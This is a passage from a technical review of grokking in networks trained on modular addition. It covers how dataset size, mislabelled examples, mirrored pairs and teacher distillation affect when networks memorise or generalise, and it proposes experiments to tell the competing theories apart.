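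Enough data does not guarantee generalisation either. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 45 of the 55 examples and, by changing only the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, could make it generalise at once, grok, memorise or fail to learn. A fast, flexible decoder can assign the same answer to unrelated points, and then the equations no longer follow. Circuit efficiency could explain why training would still favour a regular arrangement, since decoding one presumably takes less norm than storing many unrelated points.

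Varma and colleagues object that the theory concerns a specific, non-modular task with an inexpressive architecture, and that it does not explain semi-grokking. However, the theory could explain some cases of semi-grokking. A training set just below the critical fraction can fix the positions of some numbers and leave others undetermined, which would give partial accuracy. A slow final adjustment could also produce a long plateau before full generalisation. But a shortage of equations probably did not cause the plateaus that Varma and colleagues observed. The network that stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs had 1,532 training pairs, which give roughly 1,300 equations for 113 numbers, even without counting mirrored pairs.

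Ungrokking is harder to reconcile with the theory. Once a network has placed every number correctly, its embeddings satisfy the equations from any subset of the table, so the simplified loss is zero. Removing examples should therefore leave the embeddings unchanged, yet the networks in the ungrokking experiment lost the rule. The line argument may explain when a network can first learn a rule, but not why the network would later lose it.

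### Which solution forms first

Song and Ye explain grokking as a race between memorising the training set and learning the rule. As described earlier, small networks learn the rule first, even when they have enough capacity to memorise the training set.

Their fitted formulas show how large this range is. For half of a division table mod p and a network with P parameters, the time to generalise, in epochs, is about

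T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^−0.452 × P^−1.11

and the time to fit random labels is about

T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

where f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the labels take up. The table gives the resulting times for p = 113. Memorising this training set should take about 55,000 parameters.

| Parameters | Epochs to fit random labels | Epochs to generalise | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
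| 150,000 | 880 | 170 | immediate generalisation |
| 240,000 | 104 | 101 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 | grokking |
| 5,000,000 | 3.5 | 3.5 | about equal |

Memorisation time and generalisation time cross at about four times the network size at which memorisation becomes possible. In practice, consistent grokking began in somewhat smaller networks than this crossing predicts. The fitted curves cross again at about five million parameters, because memorisation time levels off while generalisation time keeps falling. As p increases, the two crossings move closer together and meet at p ≈ 168, so the curves predict that no network would grok consistently on half of a larger table.

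At 240,000 parameters, reducing the training set from 50% to 30% of the table would cut memorisation time from 104 epochs to 25 and increase the time needed to learn the rule. Both changes would widen the gap between the two times.

The race explains the upper end of the range of dataset sizes in which networks grok, where delayed generalisation becomes immediate. The critical dataset size in the circuit-efficiency theory marks the lower end. The two explanations are compatible, since Varma and colleagues also require the generalising circuit to form more slowly than the memorising one. But speed alone cannot explain why a network replaces a solution that already fits its training set. The race explanation also requires a continuing pressure such as weight decay.

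Song and Ye also varied the learning rate, weight decay, training fraction and arithmetic operation. The crossing was still associated with the start of grokking, but the size of the error changed, so a new setting needs its own calibration. Results for network depth and initial weight scale were inconclusive, with only two usable comparisons for depth and five for weight scale.

### A map of network size against data size

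*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* combines circuit efficiency with storage capacity. As networks get larger, their capacity rises and the number of training pairs needed to generalise falls. In one-layer transformers trained on addition mod 113, near-perfect validation accuracy took about 4,000 pairs at width 32 and 3,000 at width 64. Plotted against network size, the curves for capacity and pairs needed divide the graph into four zones.

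| Zone | Size of the training set | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | above the network's capacity | the network memorises part of the set, then training and validation accuracy rise together |
| Memorisation | within capacity, well below the critical size | training accuracy is perfect and validation accuracy stays near zero |
| Semi-grokking | close to the critical size | validation accuracy rises late and stops part of the way |
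| Grokking | within capacity, above the critical size | validation accuracy becomes near-perfect after a delay |

The paper calls the second zone "ungrokking", although its networks had never generalised in the first place.

Progression has a different cause from grokking. A network of width 8 cannot store 3,000 answers, so its training loss stays high until it learns some of the rule. Its parameter norm rises as it generalises, whereas the norm of a grokking network falls. The need to fit the data is enough to explain this case, without assuming a preference for efficient circuits. The outcome varied between random seeds, and not every run showed the second stage.

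The map predicts that making a network larger can make it worse. With few pairs, networks should move from progression into memorisation as they get larger, and then into the grokking zone. Validation accuracy would then rise, fall and rise again, a pattern called double descent. With 2,600 pairs, accuracy fell to zero at widths between 24 and 40 before recovering. With 3,000 pairs, it only dipped, at widths of 28 to 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 pairs it rose steadily.

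The researchers then replaced a + b with (a + b)², which made the rule harder without making the answers harder to store. This should raise the critical size and leave capacity unchanged. With 3,000 pairs, the dip became deeper, and validation accuracy reached zero at width 24. This result fits the fairly specific prediction and supports the idea that rule difficulty and storage capacity have separate effects.

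Another experiment fits the map less well. Networks learned 3,000 addition pairs together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction pairs that had random answers. They generalised on addition only when they were about 1,570 times as large as networks trained on addition alone. The paper suggests that a network needs spare capacity before it can learn the rule. If so, networks given more random answers should need to be larger, but the number of random answers made little difference to the size needed. The paper also reports only the best of three runs for each setting.

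The map separates grokking from progression by capacity, but Song and Ye found immediate generalisation in networks with several times the capacity required. The map therefore needs a further change, since the boundary between grokking and immediate generalisation seems to depend on speed as well as capacity.

Together, the two studies suggest that larger networks grok over a wider range of training set sizes. A larger network can generalise from fewer pairs within a given training time, but it also memorises faster, so it needs more pairs before the delay disappears. This holds only for moderate network sizes, because Song and Ye's fitted formulas cross a second time in very large networks.

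### How many examples the theorems require

Statistical learning theory is used to work out how many random examples guarantee a low error on new ones, and how that number grows with p. Early in training, Mohamadi and colleagues require a constant fraction of the table, so the number of pairs grows in proportion to p². Under their later result, for networks with bounded weights, the required fraction can shrink as p grows.

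Huang and Li (2025) show in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that, for a two-layer network with d hidden units, the sufficient number of examples grows in proportion to d × p, apart from logarithmic factors. This result covers ReLU and several other common activation functions. If the units compute sines and their number stays fixed, the sufficient number grows roughly in proportion to p.

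| Result | Growth in the number of pairs | Share of the p × p table |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, lower bound | p² | constant |
| Two-layer network with d units, upper bound | d × p | d/p |
| Sine network of constant width, upper bound | p | 1/p |

The last two rows leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the threshold grows, not its actual value. For scale, p pairs are 0.9% of all p² pairs at p = 113 and 0.25% at p = 401.

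Huang and Li also prove a lower bound proportional to p for learners that treat the answers as interchangeable labels. These include common optimisers when the final layer starts from independent random weights. Some such limit must exist because, if two answers never appear in training, a learner of this kind has no basis for deciding which of them belongs to a new pair.

The upper bound is of little use for the networks in most grokking experiments. At p = 113 and a width of 128, d × p is 14,464, which exceeds the 12,769 pairs in the table. Huang and Li have another bound for sine networks that does not depend on width. When the network separates the right answer from the others by a large enough margin relative to its weights, its error after n examples is at most about p/√n. That falls below 1 only when n exceeds p², the number of pairs in the table. This second bound becomes useful for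 sums of more than two numbers, which have many more possible inputs.

The bound for narrow networks depends on their limited capacity. Two sine units are enough to compute modular addition exactly, and at p = 113 such a network has only 452 weights. With enough examples, a network this small cannot fit them all without generalising. Circuit efficiency concerns networks that could either memorise the whole training set or generalise. The theorem about bounded weights is closer to circuit efficiency, because there too the wrong solutions exist but need weights that are too large.

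In the ungrokking experiment with p = 113, grokked networks kept middling accuracy at 800 to 1,000 pairs, which is seven to nine times p. The theorems suggest repeating the experiment at several primes to see whether this threshold grows with p or with p², which the circuit-efficiency argument does not predict.

### How much room each solution takes up

A loss landscape assigns a training loss to every possible setting of a network's weights. A minimum is a low point in this landscape, and its volume is the size of the surrounding region where the loss stays low. According to the volume hypothesis, training tends to end in large-volume minima because they are easier to find.

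Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, studied how the amount of data changes these volumes. Starting from a trained network, they moved the weights in 500 random directions and measured how far the weights could move before the training loss passed a threshold. Small differences in distance produce huge differences in volume. In a network with 10,000 weights, for example, shortening every distance by 1% reduces the volume by a factor of about 10⁴⁴.

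On a small dataset, training found a minimum with a larger volume than the minima it found with more data. Those smaller minima also fitted the small dataset, and they generalised much better. Adding examples shrank nearly all the minima, but those that got the new examples wrong shrank fastest and often disappeared. More data therefore improved generalisation by eliminating the large minima that training had previously found.

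This explanation closely parallels circuit efficiency, with volume in place of parameter norm. Memorising solutions lose their advantage as the dataset grows, and there could be a critical size at which they take up the same volume as generalising solutions.

The evidence is much clearer for image classification than for modular arithmetic. On images, the minimum found at each dataset size was larger than those from networks trained on more data. On addition mod 97, this ordering did not hold at larger dataset sizes, and the size of the minimum varied about as much between random seeds as between amounts of data. Fan and colleagues point out that many small minima could together occupy more volume than a few large ones. That would reconcile the hypothesis with the arithmetic results, but it would also make the hypothesis hard to test, because their method measures one minimum at a time.

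Fan and colleagues also followed networks through grokking on 2,822 pairs, or 30% of the table. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose sharply, and the volume shrank steadily. A preference for large volumes could explain why the memorising solution appears first, but not why the network then moves to a smaller region. Weight decay could cause that move. They used AdamW with its default settings, which include a little weight decay, but did not test whether it was the cause.

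### Misaligned low-loss regions

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, compare the region of weights that give a low loss on the training pairs with the region that give a low loss on the validation pairs. If the two overlap only partly, a network can enter the training region long before it reaches the overlap. Tian and colleagues argue that each new example rules out some weights, so both regions shrink as the dataset grows. They expect the parts outside the overlap to disappear first, which would remove the delay.

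In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues changed only which pairs went into training. A two-layer transformer grokked when trained on a random half of the p = 97 addition table. When a + b and b + a always went to the same side of the split, validation accuracy stayed low for 150,000 epochs in ten runs with different seeds and splits. Tian and colleagues call this anti-grokking. Prakash and Martin use the same name for the loss of test accuracy late in training.

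The result shows that the number of training pairs alone does not determine the outcome, but other theories can explain it just as well. A random half of the table contains at least one order of about 75% of the sums, while the symmetric half contains only 50%. A random 30% of the table covers about 51%, so the symmetric half resembles a much smaller random set. In the line argument, a mirrored pair adds no new equation. In the circuit-efficiency theory, a commutative memorising circuit can store both orders at once, which keeps memorisation efficient.

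Setting weight decay to zero also limits what we can conclude from this experiment by Tian and colleagues. Singh and colleagues' transformer grokked on 30% of its table with weight decay but not without it. The symmetric split might well allow grokking with some weight decay or more training.

Nobody has measured the alignment of the regions directly. Tian and colleagues instead trained networks on xʸ mod 1,997 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and gradually increased the number of values the operands x and y could take. As the dataset grew, fewer combinations led to memorisation and more led to immediate generalisation, which fits their account. However, more combinations also left the networks unable to fit even the training set. In a second test, they tried to lower the training loss while raising the validation loss. This was easy with 97 operand values, but with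 1,997 the networks could fit neither set. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the change may reflect a general difficulty in training rather than better alignment.

Calling misalignment the cause of grokking also adds little to Varma and colleagues' conditions. Weights that lie in the training region but outside the validation region belong to a network that fits its examples without generalising, so saying that the regions are misaligned is close to saying that memorising solutions exist, which is already one of those conditions. Tian and colleagues explain the later move by noting that the training loss can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%. In their run it fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002. But a memorising network can also lower its loss by scaling up its logits, so the falling loss does not explain why the network moves towards the overlap. Circuit efficiency offers a reason,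 at least when there is weight decay.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most of these explanations predict that more data help a network starting from random weights, so further experiments on such networks will not distinguish them well. A network that has already grokked is a better starting point. Suppose the network has learned addition mod 113 and continues training on 600 random pairs, fewer than the threshold found in the ungrokking experiment. Half of the runs keep weight decay, and half have none.

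| Explanation | Test accuracy with weight decay | Test accuracy without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | falls | stays high, unless gradient descent has a bias of its own |
| Determined representation | stays high | stays high |
| Race between speeds | stays high, because the network already fits every example | stays high |
| Volume of minima | falls, if there is enough noise | falls, if there is enough noise |

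The sample-complexity theorems give guarantees only for large datasets, so they can't be used to predict what happens on small ones. The misaligned-regions explanation is consistent with any of these results, since the network starts in the overlap and could stay there or leave.

Varma and colleagues found that accuracy falls with weight decay. This result is evidence against the line argument and the race as complete explanations, though both may still describe how a network first learns the rule. The runs without weight decay would test the circuit efficiency explanation against the volume explanation.

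These runs would need random noise, because under the volume hypothesis chance movements carry a network into larger regions. Small training batches would add little noise, since a network that fits all its examples has almost no gradient on any of them. Adding small random changes to the weights at each step would work better, and the experiment could vary their size. The runs should also use 64-bit arithmetic, so that rounding errors do not stop training early.

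A control group should receive the same noise while training on about 6,000 pairs, because noise can damage any circuit, and Prakash and Martin's transformer lost test accuracy without any change in its data. Testing both groups on pairs that neither trained on would keep the comparison fair. If accuracy fell only in the group with 600 pairs, and fell faster with more noise, that would favour the volume hypothesis. If accuracy also fell without noise, that would point to a bias in gradient descent, the extra influence that Varma and colleagues suspect. If both groups kept the rule, weight decay would be the likely cause of ungrokking.

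## What the examples contain: wrong labels, mirrored pairs and teacher outputs

Most of the training sets described so far were random samples of correct sums that differed only in size. Researchers have also changed the examples themselves by giving some pairs wrong answers, controlling whether a + b and b + a both appear, or replacing the answers with another network's outputs. These changes often alter the number of useful examples too, which makes it harder to tell what caused a result.

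### Wrong labels

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained networks on addition mod 97 after replacing a share of the training answers with random ones. Their standard network had two layers of weights and 500 hidden units, each squaring its input. It trained for 2,000 steps with a squared-error loss. They repeated this for 17 training fractions from 10% to 90% and 19 shares of wrong labels from 0% to 90%, and mapped the outcomes.

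The wrong labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The test pairs keep their true answers, so training and test accuracy together show whether the network memorised the wrong labels and whether it learned the rule.

| Outcome | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Treatment of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | memorises them and still generalises |
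| Partial inversion | at least 90% | in between | memorises some, gives the true sum for the rest |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | close to the share of correct labels | gives the true sum for nearly all |
| Memorisation | below 90% | at least 90% | memorises them and does not generalise |
| Forgetting or confusion | below 90% | below 90% | fits neither the labels nor the rule |

"Inversion" refers to test accuracy being higher than training accuracy, the reverse of the usual order.

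One set of runs used half the table with 35% of the labels wrong, or 1,650 of about 4,700 examples. Without weight decay, the network fitted nearly all of its labels, right and wrong, and still answered nearly every held-out pair correctly. With a weight decay of 15, test accuracy reached 100% while training accuracy levelled off near 65%, because the network gave the true sums for the mislabelled pairs. A decay of 5 produced a mixture of these two outcomes. At 20, the network first generalised, then lost both training and test accuracy as its weights shrank towards zero.

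The strength of weight decay matters more when some labels are wrong than it does in the theory of Varma and colleagues. With correct labels, both circuits can fit every example, so the strength of the decay doesn't affect the balance between them. A generalising circuit can't fit a wrong label, so the network needs extra norm to override the rule on each corrupted pair, and stronger decay penalises that norm more. The logits that Doshi and colleagues measured are consistent with this explanation. On corrupted pairs, the true answer and the false label both had high logits, and stronger decay suppressed the false label's logit relative to the true answer's.

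Stronger decay also allowed networks to generalise from smaller training fractions. The networks trained for only 2,000 steps, so stronger decay may just have helped them generalise before training stopped. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that the critical dataset size does not depend on weight decay.

Raising the share of wrong labels in a training set of fixed size reduces the number of correct examples. Doshi and colleagues attribute the robustness of larger training sets to the correct examples they contain. To isolate the effect of the wrong labels, we would have to compare training sets with the same number of correct examples. Their grid includes several such sets, such as those whose correct examples make up 30% of the table.

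| Training fraction | Share of wrong labels | Correct examples | Wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 2,823 | 0 |
| 40% | 25% | 2,823 | 941 |
| 50% | 40% | 2,823 | 1,882 |
| 60% | 50% | 2,823 | 2,823 |
| 75% | 60% | 2,823 | 4,234 |

A change in outcome from one row to the next would come almost entirely from the wrong labels (about 1% of random labels are right by chance). Doshi and colleagues do not make this comparison.

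### Telling periodic neurons from memorising ones

In a network that adds with sines and cosines, the weights of each hidden unit, or neuron, rise and fall regularly as the input number increases. Doshi and colleagues measure this with the inverse participation ratio (IPR). They take the Fourier transform of a weight vector, which splits it into waves of different frequencies with coefficients xₖ, and calculate

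IPR = Σₖ |xₖ|⁴ / (Σₖ |xₖ|²)²

The ratio is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero, 0.5 if two have equal magnitude and the rest are zero, and about 0.01 if all 97 have equal magnitude. Each neuron has three weight vectors, one for the first number, one for the second and one for the answers, and its score is the average of their ratios.

In the run without weight decay, the scores fell into two groups. Doshi and colleagues suspected that the high-scoring neurons computed the rule and the low-scoring ones stored the wrong labels, so they removed neurons one at a time. When they removed the lowest-scoring neurons first, accuracy fell on the corrupted examples but stayed high on the test set and the correct training examples. Test accuracy fell when they removed the highest-scoring neurons first, while the network still fitted the corrupted examples. Weight decay moved the whole distribution towards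 higher scores, and at a decay of 15 the memorising neurons had almost disappeared.

The roles of the periodic and low-scoring neurons are less distinct for loss than for accuracy. The periodic neurons also produce unwanted terms that average out only in very wide networks, and with little or no weight decay, the low-scoring neurons help to cancel these terms. Removing the low-scoring neurons can therefore make the network's outputs less precise without changing its answers.

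These results come from a network chosen because it has a known exact periodic solution. Networks with ReLU activations or the usual cross-entropy loss needed more regularisation to generalise despite wrong labels. One-layer transformers and three-layer MLPs avoided fitting any of the wrong labels only when trained with weight decay.

In ReLU networks, the rule and the memorised labels seem to share neurons. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on half of the p = 113 table with up to 80% wrong labels. In each neuron, they then kept only the frequency that was strongest in its output weights and deleted the rest. The filtered network reached near-perfect test accuracy even with 80% wrong labels, while the deleted parts could still fit many of the wrong labels. Sorting whole neurons into two groups, by a method that does not assume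 periodic weights, improved test accuracy much less.

At 80% noise, Liu and Lu's training set contains about 1,277 correct examples, or 10% of the table. Nanda and colleagues' transformer did not generalise from 10% of the table within 40,000 epochs. Liu and Lu trained a different network for 200,000 epochs, so we cannot conclude that the wrong labels helped. Still, a network can apparently form a working version of the rule from few correct examples while its answers show little sign of it.

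A filter can also add information that the network has not learned. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) tests an extreme case, a pure lookup table for 30% of the p = 113 pairs. The table scored between 0.76% and 0.88% on held-out pairs. Averaging its outputs over all pairs with the same sum raised the score to 100%, because grouping the pairs by their sum already applies the rule.

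Liu and Lu's filter assumes less because it selects a frequency for each neuron but does not adjust the phases, which set where each wave starts. The waves add up to the right answer only if the phases for the two input numbers sum to the phase for the output. Liu and Lu found that the phases approximately satisfied this condition, which is evidence that training had produced the rule. Applying the same filter to a network trained only on random labels would be a useful control, since there would be no rule to recover.

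### How labels drive the first steps of training

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the early growth of periodic neurons from simple statistics of the training labels. In a complete addition table, knowing only a doesn't help predict the answer, because every answer appears once in each row. The useful information is in the relationship between b and the answer when a is fixed. For a = 3, the answer is b shifted by three places. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so while the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron develops almost independently of the others.

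Let u, v and w be the sizes of one frequency in a neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. If their phases line up and a share q of the labels is random, the paper's equations give approximately

du/dt = (1 − q) C v w − λu

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. The equations for v and w have the same form. Each of the three grows faster when the other two are large, so the frequency that happens to start out strongest tends to take over the neuron.

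If u, v and w all have the same size s, they grow only when s starts above λ / ((1 − q)C). With 80% wrong labels, this threshold is five times as high as with clean labels. Random labels push the weights in directions that cancel on average, so they weaken the push towards the rule without pushing towards another. This helps explain how the rule can form despite so many wrong labels, and why too much weight decay can prevent it.

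The experiments fit a threshold. In networks trained on 80% of the p = 113 table with 10% wrong labels, the outcome depended on the weight decay.

| Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | fits all labels, test accuracy near zero |
| 0.0001 | fits nearly all labels and generalises |
| 0.0005 | generalises and rejects the wrong labels |
| 0.001 | training does not converge |

The equations also predicted which frequency a neuron would settle on. In a small test on the full table for p = 7, about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the prediction was right for 93% of those. The derivation assumes small weights and an idealised full table, and the paper does not claim that it holds throughout training. The derivation describes how periodic neurons start to grow, but does not establish whether they will later displace a memorising circuit.

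The same statistics may explain a surprising result from Liu and Lu. At the very start of training, their networks fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones with every optimiser they tried, even though the correct labels follow a rule.

Suppose we change the label of 3 + 0 from 3 to 5 in the complete p = 7 table. The wrong example now has the same first number and label as 3 + 2, and the same second number and label as 5 + 0. Early in training, examples that overlap in this way push many of the same weights in the same direction, so the network fits them faster. Two correct examples never overlap like this, because each answer appears only once in every row and column.

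On average, a wrong example has 2(1 − 1/p) of these overlaps and a correct one has 2q(1 − 1/p). With p = 113 and 10% wrong labels (q = 0.1), the averages are 1.98 and 0.20. The advantage appears in the first hundred or so epochs, so it is compatible with Song and Ye's evidence that some networks reach 99% accuracy sooner on real answers than on random labels.

### Mirrored pairs and test accuracy

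A random split of the addition table usually puts some pairs in the training set and their mirror images in the test set. A commutative memorising circuit gives both orders the same answer, so it gets these held-out pairs right. Its test accuracy roughly equals the training fraction, because about that share of held-out pairs have their mirror image in training.

For p = 113 and a training fraction of 30%, there are 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 held-out pairs. About 79 of the held-out pairs are doubles, such as 4 + 4, which have no separate mirror image. Of the other 8,860, 30% have their mirror image in the training set, so a lookup table that ignores order gets 2,658 of them right. Guessing on the remaining 6,281 adds about 56 correct answers. The total is 2,714 out of 8,939, or 30.4%, compared with under 1% for a lookup table that treats the two orders as unrelated.

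This figure depends strongly on how we choose the 3,830 pairs.

| How the training pairs are chosen | Distinct sums, ignoring order | Held-out pairs with a mirror image in training | Score of a lookup table that ignores order |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,261 | 2,658 | 30% |
| Both orders always together | 1,932 | 0 | 1% |
| Never both orders | 3,830 | 3,796 | 43% |

To keep both orders together, we would treat a + b and b + a as one item when splitting the table. This training set would then contain 1,898 such pairs and 34 doubles (a + a). No test example would be the mirror image of a training example, but the network would see only about 60% as many distinct sums, ignoring order, as in a random set of the same size. Tian and colleagues' symmetric split has the same drawback.

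A simpler solution is to leave the training set as it is and score the network separately on held-out pairs whose mirror images are not in the training set. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) did this for transformers trained on 25% of the p = 89 table or 20% of the p = 113 table. Its test for success included accuracy on these pairs, and all 20 single-block transformers passed the test.

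A network would score the 30% if it ignored order completely, but many memorising networks are still sensitive to order. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) found that a network under standard training did not reliably give the same answer to a + b and b + a, even on its training pairs, until it grokked. Penalising the network for giving different outputs for the two orders made it generalise sooner.

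Architecture can also force the symmetry. Liu and Lu point out that a network with the same input weights for both numbers cannot memorise different labels for (a, b) and (b, a). A memorising network of this type would score the full 30%. The MLPs of Doshi and colleagues have separate weights for the two positions, so they have to learn that order does not matter.

So at a training fraction of 30%, a test accuracy of 30% is weak evidence of generalisation, and a plateau at that level is not necessarily semi-grokking. The problem gets worse with more data, since a lookup table that ignores order would score about 80% at a training fraction of 80%.

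### One order only, and other chosen pairs

Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, removed mirror images from the data by keeping only one order of each pair, so the training and test sets together covered about half the table. They used a two-layer MLP with a quadratic activation. At p = 53 and a training fraction of 0.5, test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but reached at most 85%. With a training fraction of 0.8, the network generalised.

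Removing one order of each pair also halves the number of examples. Salah and Yevick tried to correct for this by increasing p to 75, where one order gives about as many examples as both orders do at p = 53. Test accuracy improved substantially but still did not reach 100%. The table below includes the number of training pairs and the average number of times each number appears in them, both calculated from p and the training fraction.

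| p and orders | Training fraction | Training pairs | Appearances per number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53, both | 0.5 | about 1,400 | 53 | groks |
| 53, one | 0.5 | about 715 | 27 | at most 85% |
| 53, one | 0.8 | about 1,145 | 43 | generalises |
| 75, one | 0.5 | about 1,425 | 38 | above 85%, below 100% |

The average number of appearances ranks these results correctly, while the number of training pairs does not, since 1,425 pairs at p = 75 did worse than 1,145 at p = 53. This agrees with the rough estimate from Nanda and colleagues' runs, in which the data needed for immediate generalisation grew in proportion to p. Four results are too few to establish a rule, and they do not show that symmetry itself matters. A closer control would train the network on about 715 random pairs from the full p = 53 table, with both orders allowed.

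Keeping only one order of each pair also makes the data uneven. If the second number is never smaller than the first, 52 appears in first position only in 52 + 52, and a network with separate weights for each position learns little about 52 in that position. Some test pairs contain a number that never occurs in the same position in training, but at a training fraction of 0.5 we expect only about four such pairs among the 716 in the test set. These are too few to explain the missing 15% of accuracy, although many other rows of the addition table also have few training examples.

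The 85% is good evidence of partial generalisation, because this test set contains no mirror images of training pairs.

In another experiment, Salah and Yevick left out the pairs whose numbers differ by 1, 2, 5 or 8 in one direction. This had no effect on grokking when the rest of the table was available. When they also kept only one order of each pair, grokking disappeared at the usual training fraction, but test accuracy reached 98.4% at a training fraction of 0.8. At p = 53, the excluded pairs make up about 7% of the full table but 14% of a one-order table, so the loss of data may again be part of the reason grokking disappeared.

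Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose their training pairs by a rule so that they could prove a theorem. They included a pair (a, b) if b − a is a nonzero quadratic residue, meaning the remainder of a square number after division by p. For p = 7, the nonzero residues are 1, 2 and 4, and 3 + 4 is in the training set because 4 − 3 = 1. The rule selects just under half the table, and every number and every answer appears equally often.

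With this training set, they prove that a wide enough network can go from 0% to 100% test accuracy while its training loss barely changes. The result requires a specially constructed starting network with at least 515,000 hidden units at p = 101, so it doesn't show that the chosen pairs are easier for ordinary networks to learn from.

Whether this choice of pairs separates (a, b) from its mirror image (b, a) depends on p. If p leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4, as 101 and 113 do, both orders fall on the same side of the split. If p leaves a remainder of 3, as 7 and 103 do, exactly one order is in training. A lookup table that ignores order would then get every held-out pair right except the doubles (a, a), scoring about 98% at p = 103. At p = 101, it would score about 1%. Test accuracies from two experiments could therefore mean quite different things, even with the same selection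 rule and nearly equal moduli.

Researchers seem to have done little other work with deliberately chosen pairs. I know of no experiment to find the smallest set from which a network can learn modular addition, or to compare many selection rules at a fixed number of pairs. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues' argument about placing numbers on a line suggests that a carefully chosen set could be much smaller than a random one, so the comparison seems worth making.

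### Learning from a teacher's outputs

Knowledge distillation can also make the examples more informative. In this method, one network, the student, learns to match the outputs of another, the teacher. An ordinary label gives only the right answer, while a teacher's output gives a probability for every possible answer, which is why it is called a soft target.

Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the addition table mod 113, or about 4,470 pairs, until it grokked. They then used it as the teacher for students learning addition mod 107. The students' loss combined the error on the true answers with the distance from the teacher's softened probabilities. Students generalised with 25% (2,862 pairs) and with 20% (2,290 pairs) of their own table. Networks without a teacher had failed to generalise at 20%.

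The number of student examples stayed fixed in this comparison, but the teacher's outputs added information because they also depend on the thousands of pairs the teacher had learned from. The form of the targets seems to matter as well as the number of pairs behind them. In another experiment, a larger network trained on both moduli at once failed to generalise from ordinary labels on 35% of one table and 25% of the other. It did generalise from the same fractions, though not perfectly, when it was trained only on the outputs of two teachers, one for each modulus.

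It is less clear what the students learn from the teacher. The two moduli often give different answers, as with 60 + 70, which is 17 mod 113 but 23 mod 107. The answers agree only when the sum is below 107, which covers about half of the student's table. Singh and colleagues avoid a direct conflict by reading the answer at the last symbol of the input and applying distillation at the operator, which comes earlier. They intend this to transfer something general about addition, but they do not report what the teacher's outputs there contain.

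Soft targets can also regularise a network by discouraging it from assigning all the probability to one answer. Singh and colleagues mention this possibility, but they did not test a teacher that had only memorised its training set. If students of such a teacher also generalised, the benefit would not come from the rule the original teacher had learned.

A related experiment suggests that a network's starting weights, and not only soft targets, can help it generalise to a new modulus. Singh and colleagues took the network that had grokked addition mod 113 and continued training it on mod 107. With ordinary labels, it learned the new task quickly but forgot the old one. With distillation, it learned the new task and kept near-perfect accuracy on the old one.

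### Thresholds stated as a number of examples

Singh and colleagues describe their result as grokking below the critical threshold, but the students were probably above the threshold as Varma and colleagues use the term. Networks that had already grokked at p = 113 kept middling accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas the students had 2,290 pairs from a slightly smaller table. The teacher may have helped the students find the generalising circuit sooner, without changing which circuit was more efficient.

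The threshold for generalising within a given time also depends on the training method, as well as on the number and content of the examples. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had not generalised from 20% of the p = 113 table after 40,000 epochs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a different optimiser, and all ten of their one-block transformers trained on the same fraction passed their test within 14,000 updates. Ten with two blocks also reached 99% test accuracy, but they later began to misclassify training pairs, and none passed.

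In the circuit-efficiency theory, the critical dataset size should depend on what the examples contain but not on how fast the network trains. If memorising circuits store a + b and b + a together, a training set with both orders of every pair might need up to twice as many examples to reach the critical size as a set with only one order of each.

The ungrokking experiment could test this with the number of examples fixed. Networks that have learned the whole p = 113 table could continue training on 1,000 pairs, with one group given 500 sums in both orders and the other given 1,000 different sums in one order each. If memorising circuits ignore order, the first group should lose more accuracy on sums that neither group trained on. If both groups lose the same amount, the circuits probably store the two orders separately.

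A similar experiment could test whether a teacher only helps students find the rule sooner or also keeps them from returning to memorising. Students that have generalised from 2,290 pairs would continue training on the same pairs with weight decay, but with ordinary labels instead of soft targets. They should keep the rule if the teacher only helped them find it sooner, so a return to memorising would mean that the soft targets had been maintaining the generalising circuit.

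## Pruned text datasets and the ratio of derived to stored facts

In modular addition, one exact rule covers every pair of numbers, and researchers can list all the pairs with their answers. Most language tasks have neither property, so a data threshold found in addition may not apply to them. Researchers have looked for thresholds in language tasks by removing examples from ordinary text datasets, and by training networks on invented facts and on questions that combine those facts.

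### Grokking on film reviews

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* covers three text datasets as well as addition. The network has to classify film reviews from IMDB and reviews of businesses from Yelp as positive or negative. The third dataset is a biomedical question-answering task from Natural-Instructions, a collection of tasks with written instructions. The researchers pruned each training set uniformly, keeping a random subset without favouring easy or informative examples.

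Grokking is not normally visible on data like this, so it had to be induced by multiplying all the initial weights of a one-layer transformer by 10 and using a weak weight decay of 0.01. On IMDB, the network had fitted its training reviews by about step 20,000, but test accuracy stayed near 50% until about step 350,000, when it jumped to about 87%.

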